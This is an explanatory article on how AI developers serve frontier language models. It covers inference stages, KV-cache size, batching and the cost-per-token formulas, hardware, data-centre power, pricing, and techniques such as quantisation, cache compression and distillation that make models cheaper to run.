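# Serving frontier AI models: how cost, custom chips and data-centre limits decide what reaches the public

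## What it takes to serve a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Those in wide use today are large language models, which use an enormous set of numbers, called parameters or weights, to predict what comes next in a text. A company trains a model once, which can occupy a large cluster of processors for months. It then runs the model every time somebody sends a request. Engineers call this inference, or serving, and each answer requires more computing capacity (compute).

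Answering one prompt takes far less computation than training a model. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) puts a recent frontier training run at about 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and one chatbot response at about 10¹⁴, so a trillion responses take as much computation as the training run. ChatGPT had roughly a billion weekly users in June 2026, so a thousand responses to each of them would reach that total.

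Once a company has trained a model, it makes a series of decisions about how to serve it to the public. It estimates what an answer will cost and looks for ways to make the model cheaper to run. It picks chips or designs its own, and finds memory, electricity and a site for them. Then it sets a price, shares out capacity if there is too little, and launches, restricts or closes products accordingly. How far these decisions determine what the public gets is an open question, because companies also withhold models for other reasons. Tests may show that a model could help attackers, a law may prevent its release, or the company may prefer to keep its best system from competitors. Outsiders can't tell from a model's absence whether it was too expensive to serve or too dangerous to release, so any claim that cost decided a particular release needs evidence about that release.

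### The path of a request

Suppose a user pastes a long contract into a chatbot and asks for a summary. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are often about three quarters of an English word. Providers charge for both input and output by the token. A lookup table then converts each token into a list of numbers, called an "embedding", which the model's layers process, as *From Attention to Disaggregation* (2025) describes.

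The model processes the whole contract at once, in a stage called prefill. For every token at every layer, the chips compute a "key" and a "value", which are numbers the model uses to relate later tokens to earlier ones. The chips store them in the KV cache, and prefill ends when the model produces the first token of the summary.

In the decode stage, the model generates the rest of the summary one token at a time, because each token depends on those before it. For each new token, the chips run the model on only the latest token and reread the cached keys and values of all earlier tokens. Without the cache, they would have to process the whole contract again for each token of the summary. If the user then asks a second question, the provider can reuse the cache and process only the new tokens, an operation that *Efficient Agentic LLM Serving over SSD-based Sparse KV Storage* (2026) calls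 "append prefill".

The cache takes a lot of room. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, give its size for one conversation, in bytes, as

2 × L × h × d × n × 2

where L is the number of layers, h the number of key-value heads (parallel sets of keys and values within a layer), d the length of each key or value, and n the number of tokens so far. The first 2 is there because the chips store both a key and a value, and the last because each number takes two bytes. For Llama 3 70B, a model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, the formula gives 1.3 gigabytes (GB) at 4,000 tokens and 42.9 GB at 128,000, against 140 GB for the model itself. GPT-3, an older design that keeps separate keys and values for every head, would need 618 GB at 128,000 tokens (a length it never supported), well above the 350 GB of its weights. And every user has a cache of their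 own.

Different parts of the chip limit prefill and decode. During prefill, the chip uses each parameter it fetches from memory to process thousands of tokens, so the speed of its arithmetic limits prefill. During decode, the chip fetches the parameters to advance each conversation by just one token, so its arithmetic units mostly wait for data. Decode speed therefore depends on memory bandwidth, the number of bytes per second that the chip can read from its memory.

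*Is a compute crunch coming?*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, works through the example of running Kimi K2.6, a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on a rack of 72 Nvidia chips. At half a byte per parameter, the model's weights take up 500 GB, and the rack can read 576 TB per second. If 100 users each send 8,000 tokens and get 1,000 back, prefill for all of them takes about 0.1 seconds on paper, and decode takes about 0.92 seconds. The rack therefore processes eight times as many tokens in prefill as in decode, in about a ninth of the time.

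Providers process requests in batches because each reading of the weights serves every user in the batch. Most of the 0.92 seconds above goes on reading the 500 GB of weights a thousand times. With 200 users instead of 100, decode takes about 0.97 seconds, so the rack produces twice the output in about 5% more time. The number of requests processed together, called the batch size, can't grow forever. The caches fill the memory, and past a certain point each user waits longer with no gain in total output.

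Real machines also fall well short of their specifications. Epoch AI fitted its calculation to 111 test runs of a closely related model and arrived at 65% of the stated arithmetic speed and 30% of the stated bandwidth. Utilisation, the share of a machine's capacity that does useful work, matters to anyone paying for the machine. According to *HyPAIC* (2026), large data centres commonly respond by running prefill and decode on separate groups of machines, so that each group can suit its own work.

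Many recent models have a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token uses only a small part of the parameters. Mixtral 8×7B, for instance, has 46.7 billion parameters but uses 12.9 billion for any one token, which cuts the arithmetic by almost three quarters. All the parameters still have to stay in memory, because the next token may need any of the experts.

### Inside the building

This work runs on accelerators, which are processors built for the arithmetic of AI models. The most common kind is the graphics processor (GPU), and most GPUs come from Nvidia. Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium are custom chips, which a company designs for its own models or cloud. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) explains that the most expensive component of an accelerator is usually its high-bandwidth memory (HBM), fast memory packaged beside the processor. HBM holds the model's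 weights and the KV caches, so it limits both what fits on a chip and how fast decode can run.

The largest models don't fit on one chip. Nvidia's Rubin GPU has 288 GB of HBM and reads it at 22 terabytes per second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*. The weights of Kimi K2.6 alone take up 500 GB. Nvidia therefore links 72 of these GPUs in a single rack so that they behave as one accelerator, with about 20.7 terabytes of fast memory in total. The weights take up a small share of that, and much of the rest is available for users' caches.

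AI chips are packed so tightly that fans can't carry off their heat. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a rack of the previous Nvidia generation draws over 100 kilowatts in a cabinet a little more than two metres tall, while an ordinary data-centre rack draws about 10. To cool the chips, a liquid coolant flows through metal plates mounted on them and passes its heat to a water circuit. Chillers outside the computer halls then release the heat into the air, some by evaporating water.

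Epoch AI estimates that cooling and other overheads at 99 large sites add 20–50% to the power that the computing equipment needs. Nvidia specifies about 40,000 Rubin GPUs for a 100-megawatt site, or 2.5 kilowatts per GPU, including each GPU's share of the power for other processors, the network and cooling. The electricity comes from the grid, on-site gas turbines, or both, with diesel generators as backup. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, was planned to start on its own gas supply and connect to the grid later.

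A data centre's distance from its users adds little to the time they wait for a reply. A signal takes about 12.5 milliseconds to get from Texas to New York, while a model that writes 100 words a second takes ten seconds to write a 1,000-word reply. A company can therefore put the data centre wherever it finds power.

### Three uses for the same chips

A developer uses its accelerators to serve users, but also to train the models it releases and to run research experiments. These experiments include testing new methods at small scale, generating synthetic training data, and developing models that never leave the company.

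In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, with only about 10% going to the final training runs of released models. They put the share at 23% for MiniMax and 12% for Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies. The estimates have wide error bars and cover only three companies, but in all three, experiments and other preliminary work cost several times as much as the final runs.

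Serving took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In an interview for Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, AI policy researcher Lennart Heim cited reports that about 60% went to research and development. If the ratio that Denain and Wu found for 2024 still held a year later, the final training runs took very roughly a twentieth of OpenAI's compute. Users and researchers would then be the main competitors for chips, and the final training runs would use far less than either.

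The same chips can often serve any of the three uses. SpaceX, which owns the developer of the Grok models, reported in its share-offering documents that it was training Grok 5 at its Colossus II data centre while renting out capacity there and at the older Colossus to Anthropic, the developer of Claude. Willison (2026) reproduces the passage, which gives the price as $1.25 billion a month through May 2029. But chips that suit one use may not suit another as well, because thousands of them must stay synchronized in a training run, whereas separate racks can answer separate users. Tom's Hardware reports that the first Colossus was inefficient for training but still perfectly workable for Anthropic's inference.

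Using chips from different makers also complicates serving. According to its prospectus, Anthropic runs its models on Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD hardware and spent years building software that assigns each job to a suitable chip (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). User demand varies through the day, so a fleet that can meet the afternoon peak has spare chips at night. Researchers can use them for training, which runs around the clock.

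When a company turns users away because it has "run out of capacity", it has usually also decided how many chips to keep for research, and it could have used some of those to serve users instead.

Outsiders usually measure capacity in H100-equivalents. OpenAI had about 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) defines the unit by peak arithmetic speed relative to Nvidia's H100 chip. But decode depends mainly on memory bandwidth, so two fleets with the same number of H100-equivalents may be able to serve quite different numbers of people.

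### How a model reaches people

Over 90% of American AI users rely on free chatbots, by Ostrovsky's figures, and those chatbots use little computation for "thinking", the extra tokens that a model generates before it answers. People using a chatbot app also don't always get the frontier model. ChatGPT's default setting, as Heim describes it, selects a model to suit each question, and an easy question may go to a cheaper one.

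A subscription buys more access for a flat monthly fee, typically $20 at the lower end. It usually has a usage limit, which caps how much the customer can use a model in a given period, because heavy users can cost the provider more than they pay.

Software developers who build models into their own products generally pay per token, through an interface called an API. In spring 2026, Moonshot charged $4 per million output tokens for Kimi K2.6, and OpenAI charged about $30 for GPT-5.5, its leading model at the time. Cloud companies also resell access. Amazon, for example, offers Anthropic's Claude through its Bedrock service, partly on its own Trainium chips. Many people therefore use a frontier model inside another company's product without opening an account with the company that developed the model.

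A developer can also limit a model to selected partners, such as a group of security firms or a few large customers, under individual contracts. The model is then in real use, but the public cannot buy it. A restricted release needs far less capacity than a general launch and gives the developer much closer control over who uses the model and for what. The restriction alone is therefore poor evidence that the developer's motive was to save capacity or to keep control.

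Finally, a developer can publish the weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can then serve the open-weight model, and whoever runs a copy pays for the chips and electricity. Weights that fill 500 GB of fast memory are too large for most people's hardware, so most people use the largest open-weight models through a company that hosts them. These models are also a little less capable than the best closed ones. When Epoch AI made its calculation, Kimi K2.6 was the most capable open-weight model on its index, scoring about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5 had in August 2025 and clearly below GPT-5.5.

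## Estimating what a token costs

The cost of a token is the chip time it uses multiplied by the price of that time. The price is easier to find, because cloud companies rent accelerators by the hour. The chip time depends on the model, the hardware and how many other people are using the model at the same moment.

### The basic formula

Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, starts with the simplest case, a model that runs on one chip and handles short conversations. To produce the next token for everyone in the batch, the chip has two jobs. It reads all the parameters from memory, which takes pN/B seconds, where N is the number of parameters, p the bytes per parameter and B the memory bandwidth in bytes per second. It also does the arithmetic. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so a batch of b requests needs 2Nb operations, and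 a chip that performs C operations per second finishes them in 2Nb/C seconds. The chip can do both jobs at once, so a step lasts as long as the slower one:

time per step = max(pN/B, 2Nb/C)

Each step produces b tokens, one for each request. Dividing by b gives the chip time per token:

chip-seconds per token = max(pN/(bB), 2N/C)

The first term shrinks as the batch grows, because more users share each reading of the weights. The second term stays the same, because every token needs its own arithmetic. The two are equal at the break-even batch:

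b* = pC/(2B)

Below b*, the chip spends time waiting for data from memory, so the provider can add another request without slowing the others or paying for more chip time. Above b*, each extra request slows all of them without making tokens cheaper. A provider with plenty of traffic should therefore run each copy of the model at b* and send further requests to another copy. The expression for b* no longer contains N, so b* depends on the chip and the number format, not on the model's size.

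That last point holds for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. In a mixture of experts, the arithmetic falls to two operations per active parameter, but the chip still has to read nearly all the weights once the batch contains more than a few requests. For example, if each token uses a random quarter of the experts, a batch of eight needs about 90% of them. Mixtral uses a little over a quarter of its parameters for each token, so its break-even batch is about 3.6 times as large as a dense model's.

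Input tokens are cheaper than output tokens because prefill processes a prompt's tokens together, so a prompt of several hundred tokens works like a batch of several hundred, even with one user. This brings the cost per input token close to the arithmetic term alone. Erdil expects providers to reach 50% or more of a chip's usable arithmetic speed in prefill and about 17% in decode, which would make an input token about a third as expensive as an output token.

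### A 70-billion-parameter model on H100 chips

Nvidia's H100 performs up to 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second and reads up to 3.35 terabytes per second. At 16 bits, each parameter takes two bytes, so b* is about 295. A 70-billion-parameter model such as Llama 3 70B has 140 GB of weights, and the chip takes about 42 milliseconds to read them.

Suppose the chip rents for $2 an hour. With one user, it produces one token every 42 milliseconds, so a million tokens cost about $23. With 295 users, it produces 295 tokens in the same time, so a million tokens cost about $0.08. A 1,000-token answer costs 2.3 cents in the first case and less than a hundredth of a cent in the second.

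The model doesn't fit on one H100, which has 80 GB of memory. With two chips, each reads half the weights, so a step takes half as long but the provider pays for twice as many chips. In the ideal case, the number of chip-seconds per token doesn't change.

Two chips are still too few for a batch of 295, though. They hold 160 GB, which leaves 20 GB for the users' KV caches once the model's weights are loaded. At 4,000 tokens per conversation, each cache takes 1.3 GB, so about 15 conversations fit. A batch of 295 needs more than 380 GB for caches, and storing those along with the weights takes at least seven H100s. Far fewer conversations fit when they are longer. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) reports that one H100 running Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, had room for about 245,000 cached tokens, enough for 119 conversations of 2,048 tokens or 7 of 32,768.

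Verma also measured the cost of running the smaller Qwen3-8B on one H100 at $4 an hour. The table compares those measurements with the formula's estimates for 8 billion parameters at two bytes each, in dollars per million output tokens.

| Batch size | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5.31 | $7.96 |
| 8 | $0.66 | $1.17 |
| 32 | $0.17 | $0.33 |
| 128 | $0.04 | $0.11 |

The formula correctly predicts how cost falls with batch size, but its estimates are too low by a factor of 1.5 for a single request and 2.6 for a batch of 128. The batch of 128 took 2.8 seconds, against 1.8 seconds for a single request, so users waited about 50% longer for tokens that cost a seventieth as much. The cheapest result, $0.063, came from continuous batching, in which the software gives each place in the batch to a new request as soon as the previous one finishes. The formula's minimum for this model is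 about $0.02.

### Long conversations

The basic formula leaves out the KV cache. Erdil adds it in a fuller version. If each token in the conversation takes up k bytes of cache and there are n tokens so far, the chip also has to read kn bytes for every request at every step. Leaving aside the extra arithmetic that long conversations need, the cost becomes

chip-seconds per token = max((pN/b + kn)/B, 2N/C)

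Only the cost of reading the weights is divided by b, so a larger batch does not reduce the cost per token of reading the caches. For the 70-billion-parameter model at 4,000 tokens, cache reads alone cost about $0.22 per million tokens, almost three times the $0.08 above. For Mistral Large 2, a dense model with 123 billion parameters, Erdil calculates that a conversation of 100,000 tokens requires 36 GB of cache reads for every new token. Those reads cost $6.06 per million output tokens at any batch size. Once the batch exceeds seven, the chips spend more time reading caches than weights. Some newer designs avoid much of this cost by compressing the cache.

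*SnowballCost* (Feng, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect with a 7-billion-parameter model on four Nvidia A800 chips. Running 64 requests at once produced 42 times the output of a single request when answers were 2,000 tokens long, but only 22.5 times when they were 32,000 tokens long.

The cache also grows as the model writes, so the last tokens of a long answer cost more than the first. Feng and colleagues express the time to decode an L-token answer as cL + dL², where c covers the weights and fixed delays and d covers the growing cache. On their four chips, the second term was about 0.5% of the total at 5,000 tokens, 12% at 131,000 and half at one million. A flat cost per token is accurate enough for ordinary chat, but a straight-line estimate fitted to outputs of 131,000 and 262,000 tokens was 40% too low for a million-token answer.

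A few very long answers can also leave most of a server's capacity unused. In another test, Feng and colleagues sent 1,000 requests at once to an eight-chip server, 11 of them set to produce very long answers. The server generated about 3,700 tokens per second until the normal requests finished, after 105 seconds. It then spent about three hours on the 11 long ones at around 130 tokens per second, so each token took about 28 times as much server time.

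### Paying for speed

Since two chips halve the time per step at no extra cost on paper, a provider might keep adding chips to make the model faster. What stops this is communication. The chips divide each layer's calculations among themselves and have to combine their partial results several times per layer before they can go on. Erdil approximates the time per step at the break-even batch as

time per step = 2at(√G − 1) + pN/(GB)

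where G is the number of chips, a the number of exchanges per token and t the time a message takes to pass between two chips, about a millionth of a second. The square root appears because the chips form a grid and each exchange involves only one row or column of it. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers with four exchanges each, so a is 320. With the prices and chip specifications used above, the formula gives:

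| Chips | Reading weights | Communication | Tokens per second per user | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20.9 ms | 0.3 ms | 47 | $0.08 |
| 8 | 5.2 ms | 1.2 ms | 156 | $0.10 |
| 26 | 1.6 ms | 2.6 ms | 236 | $0.21 |
| 100 | 0.4 ms | 5.8 ms | 162 | $1.16 |

Beyond about 26 chips, the model gets slower again, because the extra communication takes longer than the reading time it saves. For large G, the fastest setting is the one where communication takes twice as long as reading. The chips then do useful work for a third of the time, so tokens cost about three times as much as at the cheapest setting. (Here the factor is 2.6, because 26 is not a very large number of chips.)

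Erdil calls the threefold figure unrealistic because the simple version counts only the delay of each message and ignores its size. Larger batches produce larger partial results, which take longer to send over a network of limited capacity. A provider that wants more speed therefore also has to shrink the batch, so fewer users share each reading of the weights. Erdil's full version includes these limits and assumes that chips reach at most 70% of their stated arithmetic speed and 75% of their stated bandwidth. For customers who value speed highly, the recommended setup in this version is to serve Llama 3 70B on 13 chips with a batch of 136, which gives 83 tokens per second at $0.70 per million tokens. With the chips fully busy, the cost would be about $0.11 per million.

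Measurements show that adding chips brings diminishing returns. When Feng and colleagues went from one A800 chip to four, a single request ran only about twice as fast, because roughly 3.9 milliseconds of every step were overhead that the extra chips did not reduce. In *Beyond Per-Token Pricing*, Patil (2026) ran Mixtral once on two of Nvidia's older A100 chips and once on four. Doubling the chips raised maximum output by a third and the cost per token by half.

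For a trillion-parameter model, the range is much wider than threefold. *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T · Performance per Dollar*, from the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, reports benchmark results for Moonshot's Kimi models on Nvidia's GB200 racks. A million tokens, counting input and output together, cost $0.058 at about 1,203 simultaneous requests, $0.334 at about 167 and $0.705 at about 27. Each user got faster answers when there were fewer simultaneous requests, but the fastest of the three settings cost twelve times as much as the slowest.

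A cost per token means little without the speed that goes with it, because some hardware can't reach certain speeds at all. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens* compares hardware running DeepSeek V4 Pro, a 1.6-trillion-parameter model, at a target of 200 tokens per second for each user. Nvidia's B300 chips reached that speed at $1.41 per million tokens and a GB200 rack reached it at $5.92, but AMD's MI355X couldn't reach it.

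### Epoch AI's estimate for a full rack

In an example published in May 2026, Epoch AI applies the same reasoning, with prefill included, to Kimi K2.6 running on a rack of 72 GB200 chips. For requests of 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out, reading the weights takes 868 milliseconds for the whole batch. Each user adds about half a millisecond of cache reads and more than a millisecond of arithmetic, most of it in prefill.

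While the rack decodes, it can use its idle arithmetic units to process the next users' prompts, a technique called chunked prefill. The time for a batch is then roughly the total reading time or the total arithmetic time, whichever is longer. Reading takes longer until the batch reaches about 870 users. Beyond that, arithmetic takes longer, and a larger batch doesn't increase total output per second, which in theory is a little over 600,000 tokens.

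Epoch AI corrected its calculation by fitting it to 111 test runs from InferenceX, SemiAnalysis' public collection of benchmarks. The fit gave efficiencies of 65% for arithmetic and 30% for bandwidth, and a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per step. It can separate the three because they matter under different conditions. The fixed delay, for example, matters most when the batch is small. The corrected estimate is about 400,000 output tokens per second.

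The arithmetic figure is close to the 70% that Erdil assumed, but the bandwidth figure of 30% is far below his 75%. Feng and colleagues measured 63–72% for cache reads on machines with up to eight chips. The bandwidth figure is lower partly because Epoch AI's formula has no separate term for the data that chips send each other, so the 30% also reflects that time. An estimate of decode speed based only on a data sheet's bandwidth could be off by a factor of three.

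Even 400,000 may be too high. SemiAnalysis puts the cost of owning a GB200 at $1.86 an hour for a large cloud company, which at Epoch AI's rate is about $0.09 per million output tokens, prefill included. The cheapest of the three Kimi results above was $0.058 per million tokens, counting both input and output. If eight of every nine tokens are input, that is about $0.52 per million output tokens, more than five times as much. The two figures aren't fully comparable because the benchmark targeted a set speed per user, while Epoch AI looked for the highest total output and allowed for speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to check. But Epoch AI reports that its predictions were five times too high on average before calibration, though less so at high output, and that the largest runs it had were much smaller than a full rack. Both figures are well below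 the $4 per million output tokens that Moonshot charged.

Longer inputs sharply reduce output. At 25,000 tokens of input, typical of a coding agent, the rack reaches its arithmetic limit at 130 users instead of about 870. Epoch AI estimates that at 128,000 tokens, the same chips would produce about a fortieth as many output tokens as at 8,000. Output falls by more than the 16-fold increase in input length because the arithmetic needed to relate every token to all earlier ones grows with the square of the length.

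Patil measured a milder version of the effect on small models. At 25 requests per second, requests with 4,096 input tokens and 1,024 output tokens cost 2.4 to 2.7 times as much per output token as requests with 512 input tokens and 256 output tokens. A cost estimate based on how many tokens a service produces can therefore be badly wrong if it doesn't account for prompt length.

### Idle machines

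The estimates so far assume that enough requests are waiting to fill the batch. A provider pays for its chips even when they are idle, so the cost per token also depends on how often requests arrive. Patil varied the arrival rate for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model running on one H100 that cost $6.98 an hour. Each request had 512 input tokens and 256 output tokens.

| Requests per second | Cost per million output tokens | Typical wait for the first token |
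|---|---|---|
| 1 | $7.60 | 0.04 s |
| 10 | $0.79 | 0.05 s |
| 25 | $0.37 | 0.11 s |
| 50 | $0.32 | 0.42 s |
| 100 | $0.31 | 2.6 s |

At one request per second, the cost is the chip's rent divided by the few tokens requested. A 30-billion-parameter mixture of experts on the same chip also came to about $7.60, because model size hardly affects the cost when the chip is mostly idle. Between 1 and 25 requests per second, the cost fell by a factor of 20. Beyond 50, the chip had no capacity left, and additional requests only lengthened the queue.

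Across six combinations of model and number format on H100s, tokens cost 17.5 to 36.3 times as much at one request per second as at full load. On A100s, which are cheaper and slower, the range was 7 to 11.4. Patil found that most public cost calculators use only a model and a number of tokens as inputs, and that others have the user enter the chip's utilisation or assume it is 100%. If the chips produce a tenth of what they could, the true cost is ten times the calculator's figure.

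Promises about speed make full load harder to reach. Suppose a provider guarantees that 99% of requests get their first token within 300 milliseconds and later tokens at least every 50 milliseconds on average. Among the rates Patil tested, the Llama model could meet that guarantee at up to 25 requests per second, where its cost was 18% above its minimum. Mixtral, on two chips, could meet it only up to 10 per second, where its cost was 91% above its minimum. These are small models on one or two chips. A company with hundreds of millions of users can fill its batches for popular models during the day, so idle capacity probably costs it most at night and on models that few people use.

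### What outsiders have to guess

The price of chip time varies widely. SemiAnalysis puts the cost of owning an H100 at $1.17 an hour for a large cloud company in July 2026. Erdil used a rental price of $2, Verma $4 and Patil the $6.98 that Microsoft's Azure cloud charged for a version of the chip on demand. The cost per token is proportional to the hourly price, so the choice of price alone can change an estimate by a factor of six. A developer with its own data centres pays near the bottom of the range, and a start-up that rents by the hour pays near the top. Some estimates also count only the chips. Verma's, for example, leave out storage, networking and idle time.

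For closed models, the biggest unknown is usually the model itself. The formula uses the total and active parameters, the bytes per parameter and the cache size, and developers of closed frontier models rarely publish any of these. Erdil's estimate for GPT-4, $4.53 per million tokens, is based on a description of its architecture that two outside analysts published in 2023. If the actual number of active parameters were twice as high, the arithmetic part of the cost would double.

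Some analysts estimate a model's size from its price. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI keeps about half of what it charges for GPT models, while Moonshot sells access to Kimi K2.6 at close to cost. From the prices, it concludes that GPT-5.5 is significantly larger than Kimi K2.6, and that the cheaper GPT-5.4 mini is probably smaller. This is a reasonable way to guess a model's size, but using that size to estimate its serving cost would be circular, because the guess already assumes a profit margin.

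Estimates also go out of date quickly. In July, two months after Epoch AI published its GB200 estimate, Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) reported that early samples of Nvidia's next rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, delivered five times the performance per dollar of a GB200 rack on DeepSeek R1. They expected the gap to widen as the software improved.

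## Making the model cheaper to run

The cost formula gives the chip time per output token as max((pN/b + kn)/B, 2N/C), where the first term covers memory reads and the second covers arithmetic. When designing the model, a developer can reduce the number of parameters N, the bytes per parameter p and the cache per token k. Serving software can produce more tokens from each memory read or avoid repeating work the chips have already done. The provider can also send fewer requests to its large model or have the model write less. Some of these methods leave the answers unchanged, but others make them worse.

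### Fewer active parameters and fewer bits

A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, which reduces the arithmetic but hardly changes how much data must be read from memory. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them per token. At two operations per parameter, that makes 74 billion operations per token, compared with 810 billion for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token.

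The design also adds a delay that the formula leaves out, because the experts sit on different chips and tokens have to travel between them. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) calculates how far this limits speed. In its example, each chip sends each of 32 tokens to nine experts and gets the results back, which takes about 121 microseconds over a network card that carries 50 gigabytes per second. Two half-batches take turns computing and communicating, so each of the model's 61 layers takes twice that time, and the theoretical maximum for each user is about 67 tokens per second. On a rack that links 72 chips at 900 gigabytes per second, the same calculation gives a theoretical maximum of about 1,200.

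Quantisation, which stores each parameter in fewer bits, lowers p. At 4 bits instead of 16, a 70-billion-parameter model shrinks from 140 GB to 35 GB. An H100 then reads it in about 10 milliseconds instead of 42, and the cost of serving a single user falls from about $23 per million tokens to about $6. With a full batch, the cost per token falls only if the chip also does arithmetic faster in the smaller format, which raises C. Otherwise the lowest possible cost stays the same, but the provider reaches it with a quarter as many users.

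According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's V4 models store their expert weights in 4 bits, even though current chips multiply 4-bit by 8-bit numbers no faster than two 8-bit numbers. Future chips could in theory do this mixed multiplication a third more efficiently.

Rounding a model's parameters loses information, but the effect on accuracy can be small. Zhao and colleagues trained models of 16 billion and 230 billion parameters with 8-bit arithmetic and found a relative accuracy loss below 0.25% compared with 16-bit. They used these smaller models because repeated full-size training runs would have cost too much. The result applies only to models trained in low precision, which adjust to the rounding as they learn. Rounding a finished model may reduce accuracy more because the model has not made that adjustment.

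### Compressing the cache

In long conversations, chips spend more time reading cached keys and values than reading the model's weights, so the size of the cache matters more than the size of the weights. By 2019, processors could already do arithmetic up to a hundred times faster than they could fetch data. That year, *Fast Transformer Decoding* proposed shrinking the cache by having all of a layer's attention heads share one set of keys and values. Llama 3 uses a milder version, in which several heads share each set.

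DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention gives every head its own keys and values but stores them in compressed form. For each token at each layer, the model computes a list of 512 numbers called the latent vector. Each head has one learned matrix that expands this vector into a key of 128 numbers and another that expands it into a value. The cache holds only the latent vector and 64 more numbers that encode the token's position.

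At two bytes each, those 576 numbers take up 1,152 bytes per layer (*GQLA*, 2026), or about 70 KB over 61 layers. Separate keys and values for all 128 heads would take 32,768 numbers per layer, 57 times as many. The table compares V3 with two models whose heads share keys and values, and with a DeepSeek model from September 2026.

| Model | Cache per token | Cache for 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
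| Llama 3.1 405B | 516 KB | 66 GB |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 328 KB | 42 GB |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70 KB | 9 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.89 KB | 0.11 GB |

If the chip had to expand every stored vector again for each new token, it would waste much of this saving. It can avoid doing so by changing the order of the multiplications. To relate the current token to an earlier one, a head multiplies a list of numbers for the current token, called the query q, by the earlier token's key. The key is Uc, and

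q · (Uc) = (Uᵀq) · c

so the chip can convert the query once and compare the result directly with every stored c. Each comparison now covers 512 numbers instead of 128. Once the values and the position numbers are included, Epoch AI puts the arithmetic for attention at about three times the usual amount.

GPUs have spare computing capacity during decode, so it is worth doing more arithmetic to read less memory. With ordinary attention, the chip does about one operation for each byte of cache it reads. An H100 could do about 295 in the time it takes to read that byte, and *Hardware-Efficient Attention for Fast Decoding* (2025) cites a case in which GPU utilisation fell to 7%. With latent attention, all 128 heads use the same stored vector, and the formulas in *GQLA* give about 242 operations per byte.

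Another design choice trades arithmetic against memory. The chip can multiply U by the matrix that produces the query again at each step, or it can load the precomputed product from memory. That product is three times as large as the two matrices together. Geens and Verhelst (2025), in *Hardware-Centric Analysis of DeepSeek's Multi-Head Latent Attention*, simulated both options for one layer serving one user. Recomputing was faster, except on chips with unusually little arithmetic capacity relative to their bandwidth. Which option used less energy depended on the chip.

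DeepSeek's later models compress the cache further by merging the entries of neighbouring tokens. With a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 10% as much cache as the earlier V3.2 and 27% as much arithmetic per token. V4.1-Flash also shares entries between layers and stores them in 4 bits. Its cache for a million-token conversation takes about 0.9 GB, plus a small fixed-size cache for the most recent tokens. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports only a marginal loss of quality from the 4-bit cache.

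V4.1-Flash also reduces the compute needed to process prompts. The upper half of its layers gets its long-range keys and values from the output of the lower half, so most prompt tokens can skip the upper half. The model therefore uses 8 billion parameters per token in prefill and 16 billion in decode, which suits coding agents, whose inputs are far longer than their outputs.

### Training a smaller model

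Distillation lowers N in both terms. The developer trains a small "student" model to reproduce the outputs of a larger "teacher". The student is trained on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, which hold more information than the single token that appears in a text. In on-policy distillation, the student generates the text itself, and training reduces

Σ S(y) log(S(y)/T(y))

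where S(y) and T(y) are the probabilities that the student and the teacher assign to next token y. The penalty is heaviest where the student gives a high probability to something the teacher rates as very unlikely.

DeepSeek used this method to combine separate specialists in mathematics, coding and other fields into each V4 model. That saves the cost of serving several models, but it doesn't show how much a model loses when a developer shrinks it. Developers of closed models rarely publish how they made their smaller versions. The best available guide to the loss is a model family that comes in two sizes, even if the small model isn't a distilled copy of the large one.

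V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion per token, while V4-Flash has 284 billion and uses 13 billion. In DeepSeek's tests, Flash did worse on factual knowledge and on the hardest agent tasks. It reached similar results to Pro on reasoning when it was allowed more thinking tokens, but generating them offsets part of the saving in computation. For example, Flash needs roughly a quarter of Pro's computation per token, so if it uses twice as many tokens, it needs about half of Pro's computation in total.

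Smaller models quickly catch up with larger ones, though. Before the final stages of training, V4.1-Flash performed about as well as V4-Pro did at the same stage, with about a third of the parameters. DeepSeek acknowledges that V4.1-Flash still trails much larger models on scientific tasks that need expert knowledge.

### Designs that suit the available chips

The chips a developer can buy also influence how it designs its models. DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made with slower links between chips to comply with export rules. Links within a server were still about four times as fast as links between servers. DeepSeek therefore divided the model's 256 experts into eight groups, one per server, and limited each token to experts on at most four servers. This halved the worst-case traffic between servers, but the limit was unrelated to which experts would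 give the best answer.

In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, coined the term "hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Her main example is neural networks. Researchers had most of the necessary methods by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were too slow at matrix multiplication. Progress came after researchers repurposed graphics chips (GPUs) made for video games. In 2012, Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats, and a year later another team did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

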